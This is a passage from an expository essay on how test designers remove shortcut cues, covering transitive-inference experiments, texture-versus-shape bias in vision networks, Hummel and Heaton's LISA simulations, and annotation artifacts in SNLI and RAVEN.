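Psychologists had the same problem with children. Jean Piaget tested transitive inference, as psychologists call this step, with three objects, A, B and C, in order of size. The review *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains the objection that a child can answer without using B, because A is always tall and C never is. Bryant and Trabasso (1971), in *Transitive Inferences and Memory in Young Children*, therefore taught children four comparisons among five rods (A with B, B with C, C with D, D with E) and tested them on B against D. Even the four-year-olds chose correctly at least 78% of the time.

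The same change fixes the sentence test. If the question gives the four comparisons and asks whether B or D is larger, B and D each appear in two sentences, once as the larger and once as the smaller, so counting either mentions or wins doesn't help. The end items, A and E, are still easy to spot, but they are no longer possible answers.

The designer still has to apply the earlier techniques. If the sentences always run from the top of the chain to the bottom, B is always mentioned before D, and "choose the one mentioned first" scores 100%. Shuffling the sentences fixes this because each of the four sentences contains either B or D but not both, so B comes first in exactly half of the 24 sentence orders. The question also has to name B first in half the items. With five names, crossing all the factors gives 120 × 24 × 2 × 2 = 11,520 items, so in practice a designer would take a sample and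 check that the counts are still balanced.

Even then, B and D differ in the items they are paired with. B appears with A, which never loses, and D with E, which never wins. In animal experiments, where winning means earning food, some researchers think that part of A's value transfers to B. Wright describes a result that supports a similar point about people. A five-year-old and two adults with a comparable mental age learned two separate five-item series. When asked to compare B from one series with D from the other, they chose B every time, though nothing they had learned connected the two.

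A designer could lengthen the chain again. With seven items and a test on C against E, the neighbours of both also have one win and one loss each, so the clue moves a step further away. But longer chains bring costs of their own. Wright points out that three items form 3 pairs and five items form 10, so a child who fails the longer task may just have forgotten the comparisons. He goes further and argues that the five-item task, with its repeated training, draws on learned associations, while the three-item task draws on analytic reasoning. If he is right, the standard repair removed one shortcut and encouraged another. (Much of this concerns training from memory. It applies less to a reader who has all the sentences in view.)

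### Features set to mislead

A designer can make a surface feature favour the wrong answer instead of making it neutral. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2019), in *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, did this with the rewards in an ordering task. Four macaques learned the order of seven pictures, A to G, and the earlier picture in each pair was always correct. A correct choice of A earned one drop of water, B two drops, and so on up to six for F. During training on neighbouring pairs, E and F were each correct in one of their two pairs, so choosing E earned an average of 2.5 drops and choosing F an average of 3. An animal that followed average reward would therefore pick F over E and be wrong. A learning algorithm that tracked only reward never got above 60% under this scheme, whatever its settings. The monkeys learned the order and chose correctly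 well above chance.

Young children do not always ignore misleading surface cues. Wright and Dowker, in *The role of cues to differential absolute size in children's transitive inferences*, gave six- and seven-year-olds a three-item task in which the visible sizes sometimes contradicted the comparisons they had been taught. The six-year-olds remembered the comparisons as well as the seven-year-olds did, but relied more on the visible sizes.

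Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of this kind in machine vision, reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer to repaint one photograph with the texture of another, producing images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images in 16 categories, using only photographs and textures that all four of the networks they tested had classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and clicked on a category. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer, and did not mention shape or texture in the instructions.

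Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape in 95.9% of cases and the network VGG-16 did so in 17.2%. The other three networks ranged from 22.1% (ResNet-50) to 42.9% (AlexNet). The training data strongly affected this preference. When the researchers retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category, its preference for shape rose from 22% to 81%.

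Those figures describe the networks of 2018, and many newer models behave differently. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found that most models combining vision with language chose shape between about 53% and 74% of the time when picking a category, and that the wording of the prompt could move one model between 49% and 72%. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, reached the human range with an ordinary ResNet-50. They first trained it on blurred, low-contrast and weakly coloured images, then gradually improved the images to mimic how human sight develops. This raised its preference for shape from 34% to 90%, and a version that lost no accuracy reached 70%. But *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard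 vision encoders still mostly follow texture.

### What a conflict between cues can measure

The cue-conflict images have confounds of their own. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object, so the image contains much more texture than shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the score is a ratio. A model that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same 80% as one that identifies 80% and 20%, although the first identifies neither cue in most images.

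A more basic problem is that a preference between two conflicting cues does not show how much a system relies on either one when they agree. Burgert and colleagues tested this by weakening one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. After they smoothed away texture, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. After they cut the photographs into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the local outlines of objects, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. They concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape. I doubt this experiment is conclusive, because shuffled photographs are also very unlike the whole ones the network has seen. Still, it shows that "biased towards texture" is too simple a summary of the 2018 result.

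### When training leaves two rules open

Nobody controlled what those vision networks had learned about shape and texture before the test. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, solved this problem with a design in which the training items fit two rules equally well and only the test items separate them. They studied RoBERTa, a language model trained first on a large body of text (pretraining) and then on a specific task.

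In one task, a model sorts sentences into two classes. In the training items, every sentence in the first class has a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contains the word "the", while sentences in the second class have neither. A model can therefore classify every training item correctly by learning either the grammatical rule about the verb or a rule about the word "the". In the test items, sentences with an "-ing" main verb don't contain "the", and the others do. The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical rule, so a model that learned the grammatical rule gets every test item right and scores 1, while a model that learned the word rule gets every item wrong and scores −1.

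The researchers built 20 such tasks by pairing each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features, such as sentence length or whether the words are capitalised like a title. They wrote the sentences in sets of eight, crossing the grammatical feature, the surface feature and the type of sentence frame. The test sentences used different frames from the training sentences, and different words too where a task depended on knowing particular words, such as irregular verbs. Otherwise a model might have recognised a frame or a keyword instead of using either feature.

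The researchers also needed to know that a model could detect both features, since a model that cannot recognise a main verb cannot choose between the two. They first trained each model on control tasks in which only one feature predicted the answer, and excluded the results for any feature the model failed to learn.

Most models passed the controls, even some pretrained on only a million words. Yet on the ambiguous tasks, models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only the published version of RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, regularly followed the grammatical rule instead, and even that version often did not. Among the surface features, models rarely relied on sentence length but relied heavily on capitalisation.

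The training items here were all consistent with the surface rule, so it would be unfair to call that rule a mistake. Warstadt and colleagues treat the score as a measure of what a model tends to assume. They measured how strong that tendency is by replacing a few training items with ones that only the grammatical rule fits. In a task that set irregular past-tense verbs against capitalisation, the published RoBERTa needed 10 such items in 10,000 to switch to the grammatical rule. The models pretrained on 100 million and a billion words needed 100, and those pretrained on a million words never adopted it.

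## How does one published set of tasks rule out featural solutions?

Warstadt and colleagues had to infer from test scores which rule a network had learned. Hummel and Heaton instead started with a model whose workings they knew, removed parts of it, and checked which tasks it could still do. They wanted to know what a brain needs for symbolic thought, in which a relation such as "larger than" can apply to anything. They see little evidence that cats, or most other animals, reason in this way, although a cat copes well with a room it has never seen. They proposed that symbolic thought depends on the capacities to represent relations among several things and to map one set of relations onto another.

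The proposal needed tasks that no model could pass by matching object features. Otherwise, a model with neither capacity might pass them all.

### How LISA represents a relation

The model is LISA, which Hummel and Keith Holyoak published in 1997 to simulate reasoning by analogy. It is a network of simulated neurons, called units. The lowest units stand for features, such as "human" or "adult". Higher units stand for objects, for the roles in a relation, for pairings of a role with an object, and for whole statements. The names are for human readers and have no effect on the model.

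"The lion is larger than the monkey" and "the monkey is larger than the lion" involve the same two animals and the same two roles, so the same units are active for both. Something else has to record which animal has which role. Dynamic binding does this by temporarily pairing each role with whatever fills it, without changing the representation of either.

LISA uses timing to represent which animal is larger. When the unit for the whole statement becomes active, it excites one unit for "larger + lion" and another for "smaller + monkey". These two units inhibit each other, and random noise determines which fires first. That unit shuts off after about 12 to 25 milliseconds of simulated time, and then the other fires. The features of "larger" therefore fire together with those of the lion, and the features of "smaller" with those of the monkey. For the opposite statement, the same features fire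 in different pairs.

In *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-domain Generalization*, Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2022) use a video game with a paddle and a ball to explain why the parts have to stay unchanged. Suppose a network has a unit that fires only when the paddle is at position 10 and the ball at position 11. Whatever the network learns about that unit is useless when the paddle is at 12 and the ball at 15. A general "left of" unit would work anywhere on the screen, but the network would also need the binding, which indicates which object is on the left, to tell which way to move the paddle.

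In this literature, a predicate is a representation that can be bound to things in this way. A single-place predicate applies to one thing, as in "x can be walked on", while a multi-place predicate relates several, as in "x can fit inside y". Some apparent relations reduce to single-place predicates. To grasp a glass, you need the distance between the glass and your hand, but since one of the two things is always your hand, a "distance from hand" property of the glass is enough. "Can fit inside" does not reduce this way because both things can vary. In LISA, a multi-place predicate has a unit that joins the separate role pairings into one statement.

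Structure mapping means finding a consistent set of correspondences between two situations, such as matching the sun to an atom's nucleus and the planets to its electrons. LISA activates the statements about one situation a few at a time. Their features activate similar statements about the other situation, and LISA strengthens the connections between units that are active together. Each element can correspond to only one element in the other situation, so early correspondences constrain later ones.

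### Four architectures and 17 simulations

Hummel and Heaton turned off structure mapping by setting the learning rate for its connections to zero instead of the usual 0.9. To remove multi-place predicates, they replaced each relation with two single-place predicates that had exactly the same features. For example, "smaller than (toy, box)" became "small (toy)" and "large (box)". All versions of the model therefore had the same features and differed only in whether they could group the two roles.

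Switching relations and mapping on or off gives four architectures: dynamic binding alone, binding with relations, binding with mapping, and all three. Each of the four tasks requires a different one of these combinations.

Hummel and Heaton tested four architectures on four tasks, but ran 17 simulations rather than 16 because they tried two versions of the binding-only architecture on the toy task, the one task that needs relations but not mapping. The two versions lack relations in different ways. One represents a cat, which they assume neither perceives nor remembers relations between objects outside itself. The other represents a person with Balint's syndrome, caused by damage to both parietal lobes, who cannot perceive more than one object at a time but may remember relations from before the damage.

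There was some reason to expect that a model without relations could use mapping to solve a task that requires them, though its failure may seem obvious. The full LISA can match "Bill killed Fred" with "Jack caused Joe to die", although the two have different numbers of roles. A model with mapping but no relations might likewise solve the task using "large" and "small" in place of "larger than".

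All the architectures also ran without LISA's normal ability to copy whole statements from a familiar situation into a new one and substitute the new objects. Only a model with mapping can use this ability, so including it would have made the comparison unfair.

### What the model had to infer

Each task has two parts, which Hummel and Heaton call Perception and Memory. Perception describes a new scene, and Memory describes a single earlier one. The model has to infer an affordance, a use that an object offers, such as being walked on. One unit represents the affordance and is connected to a statement in Memory but to nothing in Perception. The new scene contains a critical object, to which the affordance should apply, and another object, to which it should not.

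Hummel and Heaton determined the model's answer by recording the activity of four units over time. The model succeeds if the affordance unit fires in step with a feature of the critical object and out of step with a unit that represents the lack of the affordance. It fails if the affordance unit fires at other times or in step with the wrong object.

The objects themselves give nothing away. In the first task, the new scene has a table and a bowl, and the remembered one has a shelf and a vase. The table has two features, "table" and "token", where "token" just marks it as an individual thing. The shelf has "shelf" and "token", and the vase has "vase" and "token". The table thus shares exactly one feature with each, and the same is true of every new object and every remembered object in all four tasks. (The worked example for the toy task lists "thing" instead of "token" for the remembered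 objects. This appears to be a slip, as the abstract version of the same task has "token".)

The predicates are different. Each has a list of features of its own, and the number it shares with the predicates in Memory varies. The following counts come from the feature lists in the paper:

| New fact | Features shared with the right match | Features shared with the strongest wrong match |
|---|---|---|
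| The table is large and flat | 4 (shelf) | 1 (vase) |
| The toy is small | 3 (mouse) | 4 (fork) |
| The box is large | 3 (breadbox) | 4 (table) |
| The stick is long and thin | 4 (stick that worked) | 0 (stick that did not) |
| The stick has a certain colour | 0 (stick that worked) | 4 (stick that did not) |
| The water tank's role in the connection | 3 (tank) | 4 (base) |
| The filter basket's role in the connection | 2 (basket) | 4 (carafe) |
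| The water tank is open | 2 (tank) | 3 (switch) |

### A surface and a toy

The surface task resembles a cat deciding whether it can walk on a table. The shelf in Memory is large and flat, and its predicate carries the affordance "can walk on". The table's predicate shares four features with the shelf's and only one with the vase's. When "large and flat" fires together with the table, it activates the matching predicate in Memory and its affordance. All four architectures passed in about the same number of steps, so the extra capacities did not slow the model down.

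In the toy task, the model has to infer that a small toy can go on top of a large box. Its memory contains a mouse that was smaller than a breadbox and could go on top of it, a small fork that lacked this affordance, and a large table. The predicates favour the wrong match because "small" as it applies to the toy shares three features with the mouse's role but four with the fork's, and the box is likewise closer to the table than to the breadbox.

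The two architectures with relations passed this task. Both binding-only versions failed, and so did the mapping-only architecture, even when Hummel and Heaton ran it through the facts twice so that it could use any correspondences it had found the first time. The failure of the Balint's version shows that a relation in memory did not help the model when it could not also perceive one. Hummel and Heaton therefore predict that people with Balint's syndrome will be unable to judge whether one unfamiliar object can be stacked on another.

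In the graphs, the toy at first tended to fire with the unit for the missing affordance in every architecture, since the fork was the closer match. Only the architectures with relations later overcame this tendency. Hummel and Heaton attribute the change to the unit that joins the two roles into one statement, and the feature counts fit this explanation. "Smaller than (mouse, breadbox)" shares three features with the toy's role and three with the box's, six in total, while the fork and the table are in separate statements that share four each.

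### A stick and a coffee maker

The stick task is modelled on how chimpanzees use sticks to get termites out of a mound. Suppose there are two new sticks, one long, thin and brown, and the other grey. The model remembers a long, thin, grey stick that worked and a brown stick that did not.

The new stick's shape shares four features with the shape of the stick that worked and none with the shape of the stick that failed. Its colour shares four features with the colour of the stick that failed and none with the colour of the stick that worked. An architecture with mapping can store the correspondence between the shapes and use it when the colour becomes active. Each object can correspond to only one other, so the architecture then favours matching the new stick's colour to the colour of the stick that worked, where the affordance unit is. The mapping-only architecture and the one with both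 capacities passed.

Here too the graphs show an early error. Until about step 270, both of these architectures failed to connect the affordance with the new stick. Between steps 270 and 380, after they had learned the correspondence, they got it right. (The paper is unclear about the procedure. The description of the task says that each fact fired once, but the discussion credits the correct inference to a second firing.)

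This is a little odd as an account of termite fishing, because the model stores a stick's usefulness with its colour rather than its shape, which is what matters. But this arrangement makes the task depend on mapping. If usefulness were stored with shape, the binding-only architecture could presumably find it by matching features, as it did with the table.

The last task is to work out where to pour water into an unfamiliar coffee maker, a Braun KF20. Its water tank is above the filter basket, while the remembered machine's tank is beside the basket. The model first has to match the connected tank and basket in one machine with those in the other, although each part's role shares more features with something else. It then has to use that match to interpret the fact that the new tank is open, which shares three features with a statement about the on/off switch and only two with the statement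 that water can go into the tank.

Only the architecture with capacities for both relations and mapping passed. A model without mapping should find the right tank in the first step, but it cannot store the correspondence for the second. If a model has mapping but lacks relations, it can store correspondences, but the features lead it to the wrong ones.

The paper's text and table differ slightly here. The basket's role shares three features with the right match according to the text, but two according to the table. The text also names the open carafe as the distraction for the open tank, although those two predicates share no features in the table. The features favour a wrong match in both versions.

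| Architecture | Surface | Toy | Stick | Coffee maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding only | Pass | Fail (both versions) | Fail | Fail |
| Relations only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Mapping only | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Relations and mapping | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

These results all come from single graphs. The paper gives no success rates over repeated runs, which would have been useful because the model includes random noise.

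### Are the features really uninformative?

Hummel and Heaton write that the features of the objects were "completely uninformative about the correct inference". This is true, but in the abstract they make the broader claim that "no task could be performed based on any diagnostic features". In the surface task, a program that picked the remembered predicate with the most shared features would choose the shelf over the vase, by four shared features to one. The features of the predicates are diagnostic there, and Hummel and Heaton also write that the predicates determine which object corresponds to which.

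This is not a mistake in the design, because a surface is suitable for walking on by virtue of being large, flat and level, and a test of that affordance has to let those properties count. The neutral object features rule out solutions based on the identity of the table, such as its resemblance to the shelf in some irrelevant respect. But because those properties count, a pass on the surface task is evidence only of matching properties and binding the result to the right object.

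In the other three tasks, some features in the predicates are misleading, not just neutral. The same matching program would choose the fork over the mouse and be misled by the stick's colour and the open tank. The weaker architectures' failures on these tasks therefore show that they were following the features. LISA could not have learned to reverse the misleading rule, because it gets only one remembered scene and no feedback on its answers.

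The passes are harder to interpret, because a program that added up shared features over whole statements would also get the toy task right. The relation between the mouse and the breadbox scores six, and its competitors score four each. The program would get the first step of the coffee-maker task right the same way, by five to four. It needs the two roles to be grouped into one statement, which is the capacity Hummel and Heaton want to test, but it doesn't need to know what the relation is.

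The designers also chose the grouping. They wrote the mouse and the breadbox as a pair and left the fork and the table separate, although a fork is smaller than a table too. If Memory had contained "smaller than (fork, table)", that statement would have shared eight features with the new scene and would presumably have been chosen as the match. A harder version could include a second remembered relation with the roles reversed, so that a solver could not find the right match just by picking the only pair in Memory.

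### Why the representations are hand-made

Hummel and Heaton chose every feature by hand. An algorithm Hummel developed with another colleague in 2017 can generate LISA's features automatically, but they say that its output is very hard to understand and impossible to control precisely. Comparing three shared features against four requires exact control. With features learned from data, nobody could be sure that the wrong match was the closer one.

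LISA also receives its relations as a list of statements, so it never has to discover from a picture that the toy is smaller than the box. Supplying the relations makes sense because Hummel and Heaton wanted to know what a system can do once it has such representations. A same-different test of a neural network addresses a different question, since most of the difficulty there is finding the relation in the input.

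This also qualifies their statement that each architecture generalised from a single training example. There was only one remembered scene, but the model already had separate units for the relevant properties and, in two of the architectures, a relation whose roles were in the right order. An animal or a child has to learn these or be born with them. Doumas and colleagues address part of this gap with an extended model, built from LISA and its successor DORA, that learns relations from simple visual inputs without being told what they are. It used reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour according to reward, to learn to play one of the video games Breakout and Pong, and could then transfer what it had learned to the other on first exposure.

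Hummel and Heaton chose LISA because it was known to handle both relations and mapping, its operation can be explained, and they could remove either capacity while leaving the rest intact. They used the 1997 version because it is simpler than later ones and sufficient for these tasks. They did not test any conventionally trained networks. They hold that a network with a suitable architecture can perform any task on which it is directly trained, so they would presumably have learned little from a good score after such training about which capacities the task needs.

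The simulations therefore support the conclusion that relations and mapping do different jobs in LISA, and that neither makes up for the absence of the other. Removing parts of one model cannot show that every system that passes such tasks must have both, because a different architecture might do the same work by other means.

### Transformers and the tent on a seagull's wing

Hummel and Heaton acknowledge that transformers, the networks behind current language models, seem to contradict their argument. These networks have no obvious mechanism for dynamic binding, multi-place predicates or structure mapping, yet they converse fluently and solve at least some analogies. Hummel and Heaton suggest that the training text may be so vast that its statistics are enough to solve such problems, or that transformers may have a substitute for dynamic binding because they adjust the weight of each part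 of the input as they go. They doubt that this substitute is fully flexible, because the adjustments themselves depend on training.

The paper's main objection is that transformers do not represent a role separately from the things that usually fill it. If so, they should struggle with unusual combinations. As an illustration, three systems available in 2025 (OpenAI's o4-mini-high and o3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) were asked for a photorealistic image of a tent on the wing of a plane that is parked on the wing of a seagull. Many of the pictures merged the plane with the bird, put objects in the wrong places or added stray body parts.

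The pictures are striking, but this example was not a controlled test and was prepared with less care than the feature counts. It used one prompt, with no matching prompt for an ordinary arrangement of similar objects, and no scoring. The prompt also uses "wing" in two senses, which could cause confusion by itself. The paper says that people have no difficulty imagining the scene, but does not report asking anyone to draw it.

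Hummel and Heaton expected the example to become outdated. They write that once a network has trained on a picture that fits the prompt, that error will disappear while "the class of errors will persist". In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander describes an earlier dispute over a similar case, a three-year bet on five image prompts, one of which called for a fox wearing lipstick. In June 2022 the best available model got none of the five right. It put the lipstick on an astronaut instead of the fox, and one picture was half fox and half astronaut. By 2025 the judge agreed that Alexander had won. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted the result on those prompts but not the conclusion that models had mastered composition in general.

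Newer models handle at least some scenes of this kind. In April 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. The animals are separate and in the right order, although the astronaut has grasping toes. This informal example is very similar to the scene with the tent, the plane and the seagull, but it is only one picture.

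Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*. They took 113 pairs of concepts that rarely appear together, constructed a common counterpart for each, and had another model score the resulting images. Ten open models averaged about 0.97 out of 1 on the common pairs and 0.85 on the rare ones. Every model did worse on the rare pairs, as Hummel and Heaton would predict, but none came close to failing completely. The experiment did not include the strongest commercial models.

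Unfamiliar combinations cannot explain all the remaining errors. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) used scenes of plain coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, where no shape has a usual place. Each prompt gave the number of objects and one further condition. Gemini-3-Pro-Image satisfied 85% of these prompts and GPT-Image-2 satisfied 58%. With the count ignored, the figures were 89% and 83%, so much of GPT-Image-2's shortfall came from drawing the wrong number of objects.

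Both models did best when the condition concerned single objects. They had more trouble with rules such as "only objects that are red can be to the right of any object", where Gemini-3-Pro-Image succeeded 53% of the time and GPT-Image-2 30%. Such rules are logically complicated as well as relational, so the drop is not a pure measure of how well the models handle relations. When a prompt combined three conditions, success fell to 48% and 20%. The errors that remain in the better models are often small ones, such as a reversed relation, and not the merged objects of 2025. (Abraham and colleagues ran both models at cheaper settings, which may have lowered the scores.)

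Scores depend heavily on how hard the prompts are. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, note that scores on GenEval, an older test of objects, colours and simple arrangements, have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. On their 801 prompts, which they chose to be as difficult as possible, the best image model, Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement only 23.9% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote code to draw each picture instead of generating it directly, reached 40.5%.

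In a further test, a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 drew them. This raised the overall score from 14.9% to 33.0%, which means many of the failures came from working out what the picture should contain, not from drawing it. But the score fell from 18.4% to 12.5% on prompts about space and three-dimensional layout.

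## Why do clues survive, and how can they be found?

Hummel and Heaton could count every feature in their tasks because they had chosen each one by hand. Nobody can count every feature in a large benchmark written by many people. For SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs mentioned earlier, online workers read a sentence called the premise and wrote three others called hypotheses. One had to follow from the premise (entailment), one had to contradict it (contradiction), and one had to do neither (neutral).

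*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) traces clues in SNLI to the habits of these workers. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on a loading dock, the neutral one is that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for any of the sticks. All three are good answers, but workers often wrote entailments by dropping details such as gender or number, neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose, and contradictions by adding "not". These habits are visible only as a pattern across many items, so someone who reads this item alone will find nothing wrong with it.

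### From a writer's habit to a biased label

Gardner and colleagues use a simple model to work out how strong such a pattern becomes. Suppose a writer draws film reviews from a source in which the word "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews. Whenever it turns up in a negative review, the writer discards the review with probability r and draws another. (Gardner and colleagues do not think people really write this way, only that the results are similar.)

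Take 1,000 reviews that contain the word, 500 of them positive and 500 negative. If r = 0.2, the writer keeps all the positive ones and 400 of the negative ones, so the probability that a review with "amazing" is positive rises from 1/2 to 500/900, or 5/9. In general:

p(positive | "amazing") = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is 1/2 when r = 0 and rises to 1 when r = 1. The replacement reviews come from the same source and go through the same selection, so they do not change the ratio. The formula also does not depend on the number of reviews, so collecting more in the same way will not reduce the bias.

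A larger dataset does make the bias easier to detect. If the word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those reviews are positive, the usual test statistic is:

z = (p̂ − ½) / √(¼ / n) = 2√n (p̂ − ½)

With p̂ = 5/9, this simplifies to √n / 9, so z reaches 5 when n = 45², or 2,025 occurrences. The threshold is this high because a designer has to test every word in the dataset. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and at the ordinary 1% level about 280 of them would look biased by chance. Gardner and colleagues divided the 1% by the number of words, which gives a threshold of about 5.

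The figure of 2,025 assumes an observed share of exactly 5/9. The share varies around that value with binomial variance p(1 − p)/n, which here equals (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n). (The paper's formula squares the part before 1/n, apparently by mistake.) At 2,025 occurrences, the standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points, or about one unit of z, so the test would miss the bias about half the time. With 4,000, it would detect the bias about 98% of the time.

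### Biased words in SNLI

SNLI has three labels, so an uninformative word should appear with each of them a third of the time. Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of words that did not. Earlier studies had mostly ranked words by how strongly they predicted one label, which picks out extreme cases such as "nobody", an almost certain sign of a contradiction. The z-test also accounts for how often a word occurs, so it can detect slight biases in common words. The words "for" and "to" scored highest for the neutral label, and "there" scored highest for entailment. This fits the workers' habits of adding a purpose with "to" or "for" and restating a scene in general terms with "there are".

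Such biases can be far too small for a reader to notice. A word that appears with one label 35% of the time, instead of 33.3%, reaches z = 5 after 20,000 occurrences.

Networks do learn these clues. Gardner and colleagues tested a language model trained on SNLI by giving it single words as input, comparing the 50 words most strongly tied to each label with 50 weakly tied ones. The strongly tied words raised the model's probability for their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. A model trained on RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, showed a difference of only 2.2 points for entailment. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so these figures may not hold for whole sentences.

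### Can balancing remove the clues?

Hiring more writers averages out personal habits, but not habits that all the writers share or that the instructions encourage.

Another approach is to edit the finished items. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong assumptions, the practical way to remove the bias is to have about half of the edits change the label. They compared two datasets that other researchers had edited. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, 43% of edits changed the label for the median word, and few biased words remained in the edited questions. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews were about as biased as the originals. This can happen because an editor who makes a favourable review unfavourable by changing "amazing" to "terrible" leaves both words tied to their usual labels. The paired sentences about the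 dax and the wug avoid this problem because both versions contain the same words.

Designers can also use a model as a filter, repeatedly discarding the items or wrong options that it handles easily. SWAG, HellaSwag and WinoGrande are three common-sense tests filtered this way. The best models at release scored 59%, 47% and 79%, but within a year or two larger ones scored 86%, 93% and 90%. Some of this improvement may reflect real ability, since a higher score does not show how a model got it. But Schwartz and Stanovsky, who describe the result of such filtering as an arms race, suspect that larger models find subtler clues that the filter missed.

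Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that better filters cannot end this race, because balancing single words leaves clues in longer phrases, while balancing every combination of words removes the meaning along with the clues. They leave open whether some level of balancing in between would remove only the unwanted patterns, and whether any procedure could find it.

They propose changing how models learn instead:

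- Training text could include more negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor, so that models learn when a word's usual meaning does not apply.
- Models could decline to answer or ask a question when the text is unclear. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a sentiment model a reviewer's remark that, to their great surprise, a film had turned out different from what they thought. The remark could be praise or criticism, but the model called it positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of the words "great" and "surprise".
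- Researchers could stop training models on large sets of task examples, and give them only a few examples or none. The models would then have less chance to learn the habits of that dataset's writers.

The last of these is now a common way to use language models. It helps less with testing because, as Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge, a model may already have learned useful clues from its general training text, so a designer still needs to know which clues a test contains.

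### Clues that word counts miss

The z-test is quick and needs no trained model, but it examines one feature at a time. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* that such statistics cannot reveal an abstract clue, such as how many words a premise and a hypothesis share. A designer could also count shared words, but would first have to think of doing so.

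They suggest starting from a trained model's answers. Their method finds the training items that most influenced an answer, then highlights the words in those items that mattered most. They tried it on film reviews in which the writer sometimes gives a score, such as "8/10". A model trained on these reviews did use the scores. When the researchers replaced each score with its opposite, so that 9 became 1, the model changed its answer on 34 of 100 test reviews. The best version of their method listed a number among its top five words for 99 of the 100 reviews. The z-test's top five for the whole dataset included no numbers, though its top ten included one. The comparison favours their method, because every test review contained a score. Choosing suitable test items is the hardest part of the method, and it again depends on suspecting the right clue.

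### Hiding part of the item

A partial-input baseline is a broader check, because it does not require the designer to name the clue. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe four steps:

1. Choose which part of each item to keep.
2. Delete the rest from both the training items and the test items.
3. Train a new model on what remains.
4. Score it on the reduced test items.

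For SNLI, the natural choice is to delete the premise and keep the hypothesis. Nobody can tell whether "the boy is crying" follows from a premise they have not seen, so a model should do no better than always giving the most common label, which would score 34.3%. Feng and colleagues' model scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone, compared with 88.3% with both sentences. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports the same kind of check on ten datasets. On six of them, a hypothesis-only model did significantly better than always giving the most common label.

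The same check revealed a flaw in RAVEN, a collection of computer-generated puzzles from 2019. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing, and the solver picks the missing figure from eight options. Networks that saw the options but not the grid could solve most of the puzzles, while random guessing would solve only 12.5%.

The designers made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right one. Suppose the right answer is a large black triangle, and two of the wrong options change its shape, two its size and three its shade. Six of the eight options are then triangles, six are large and five are black, so a solver can find the right answer without using the grid by combining the most common shape, size and shade.

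In a repaired version, I-RAVEN, the eight options are typically every combination of two values for each of three attributes, such as triangle or square, large or small, and black or white. Each value appears in exactly four options, so no option has more in common with the rest than any other. Choosing by the most common values scores 12.5%, the same as guessing, and the accuracy of networks that saw only the options fell to about that level.

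### Measuring what each part contributes

Accuracy on a reduced item shows that a clue exists, but does not directly show how much of the task the clue accounts for. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured this by altering SNLI items in several ways, training a model on each altered version and calculating how much usable information remained. With three equally common labels, there are about 1.58 bits of uncertainty to remove. The figures below are averages in bits for BERT, a 2018 language model.

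| Correct label | Both sentences | Both, with words shuffled | Hypothesis only | Premise only | Shared words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.188 | 1.130 | 0.573 | 0.032 | 0.415 |
| Neutral | 1.064 | 0.984 | 0.553 | −0.016 | 0.177 |
| Contradiction | 1.309 | 1.224 | 0.585 | −0.016 | 0.298 |

In SNLI, the hypothesis alone provides about half of the usable information. The premise alone provides almost none, as expected, since workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for the same premise. Shuffling the words makes little difference, even though a model trained on shuffled words can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". A high score on SNLI is therefore weak evidence that a model uses word order.

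### Training on the test set

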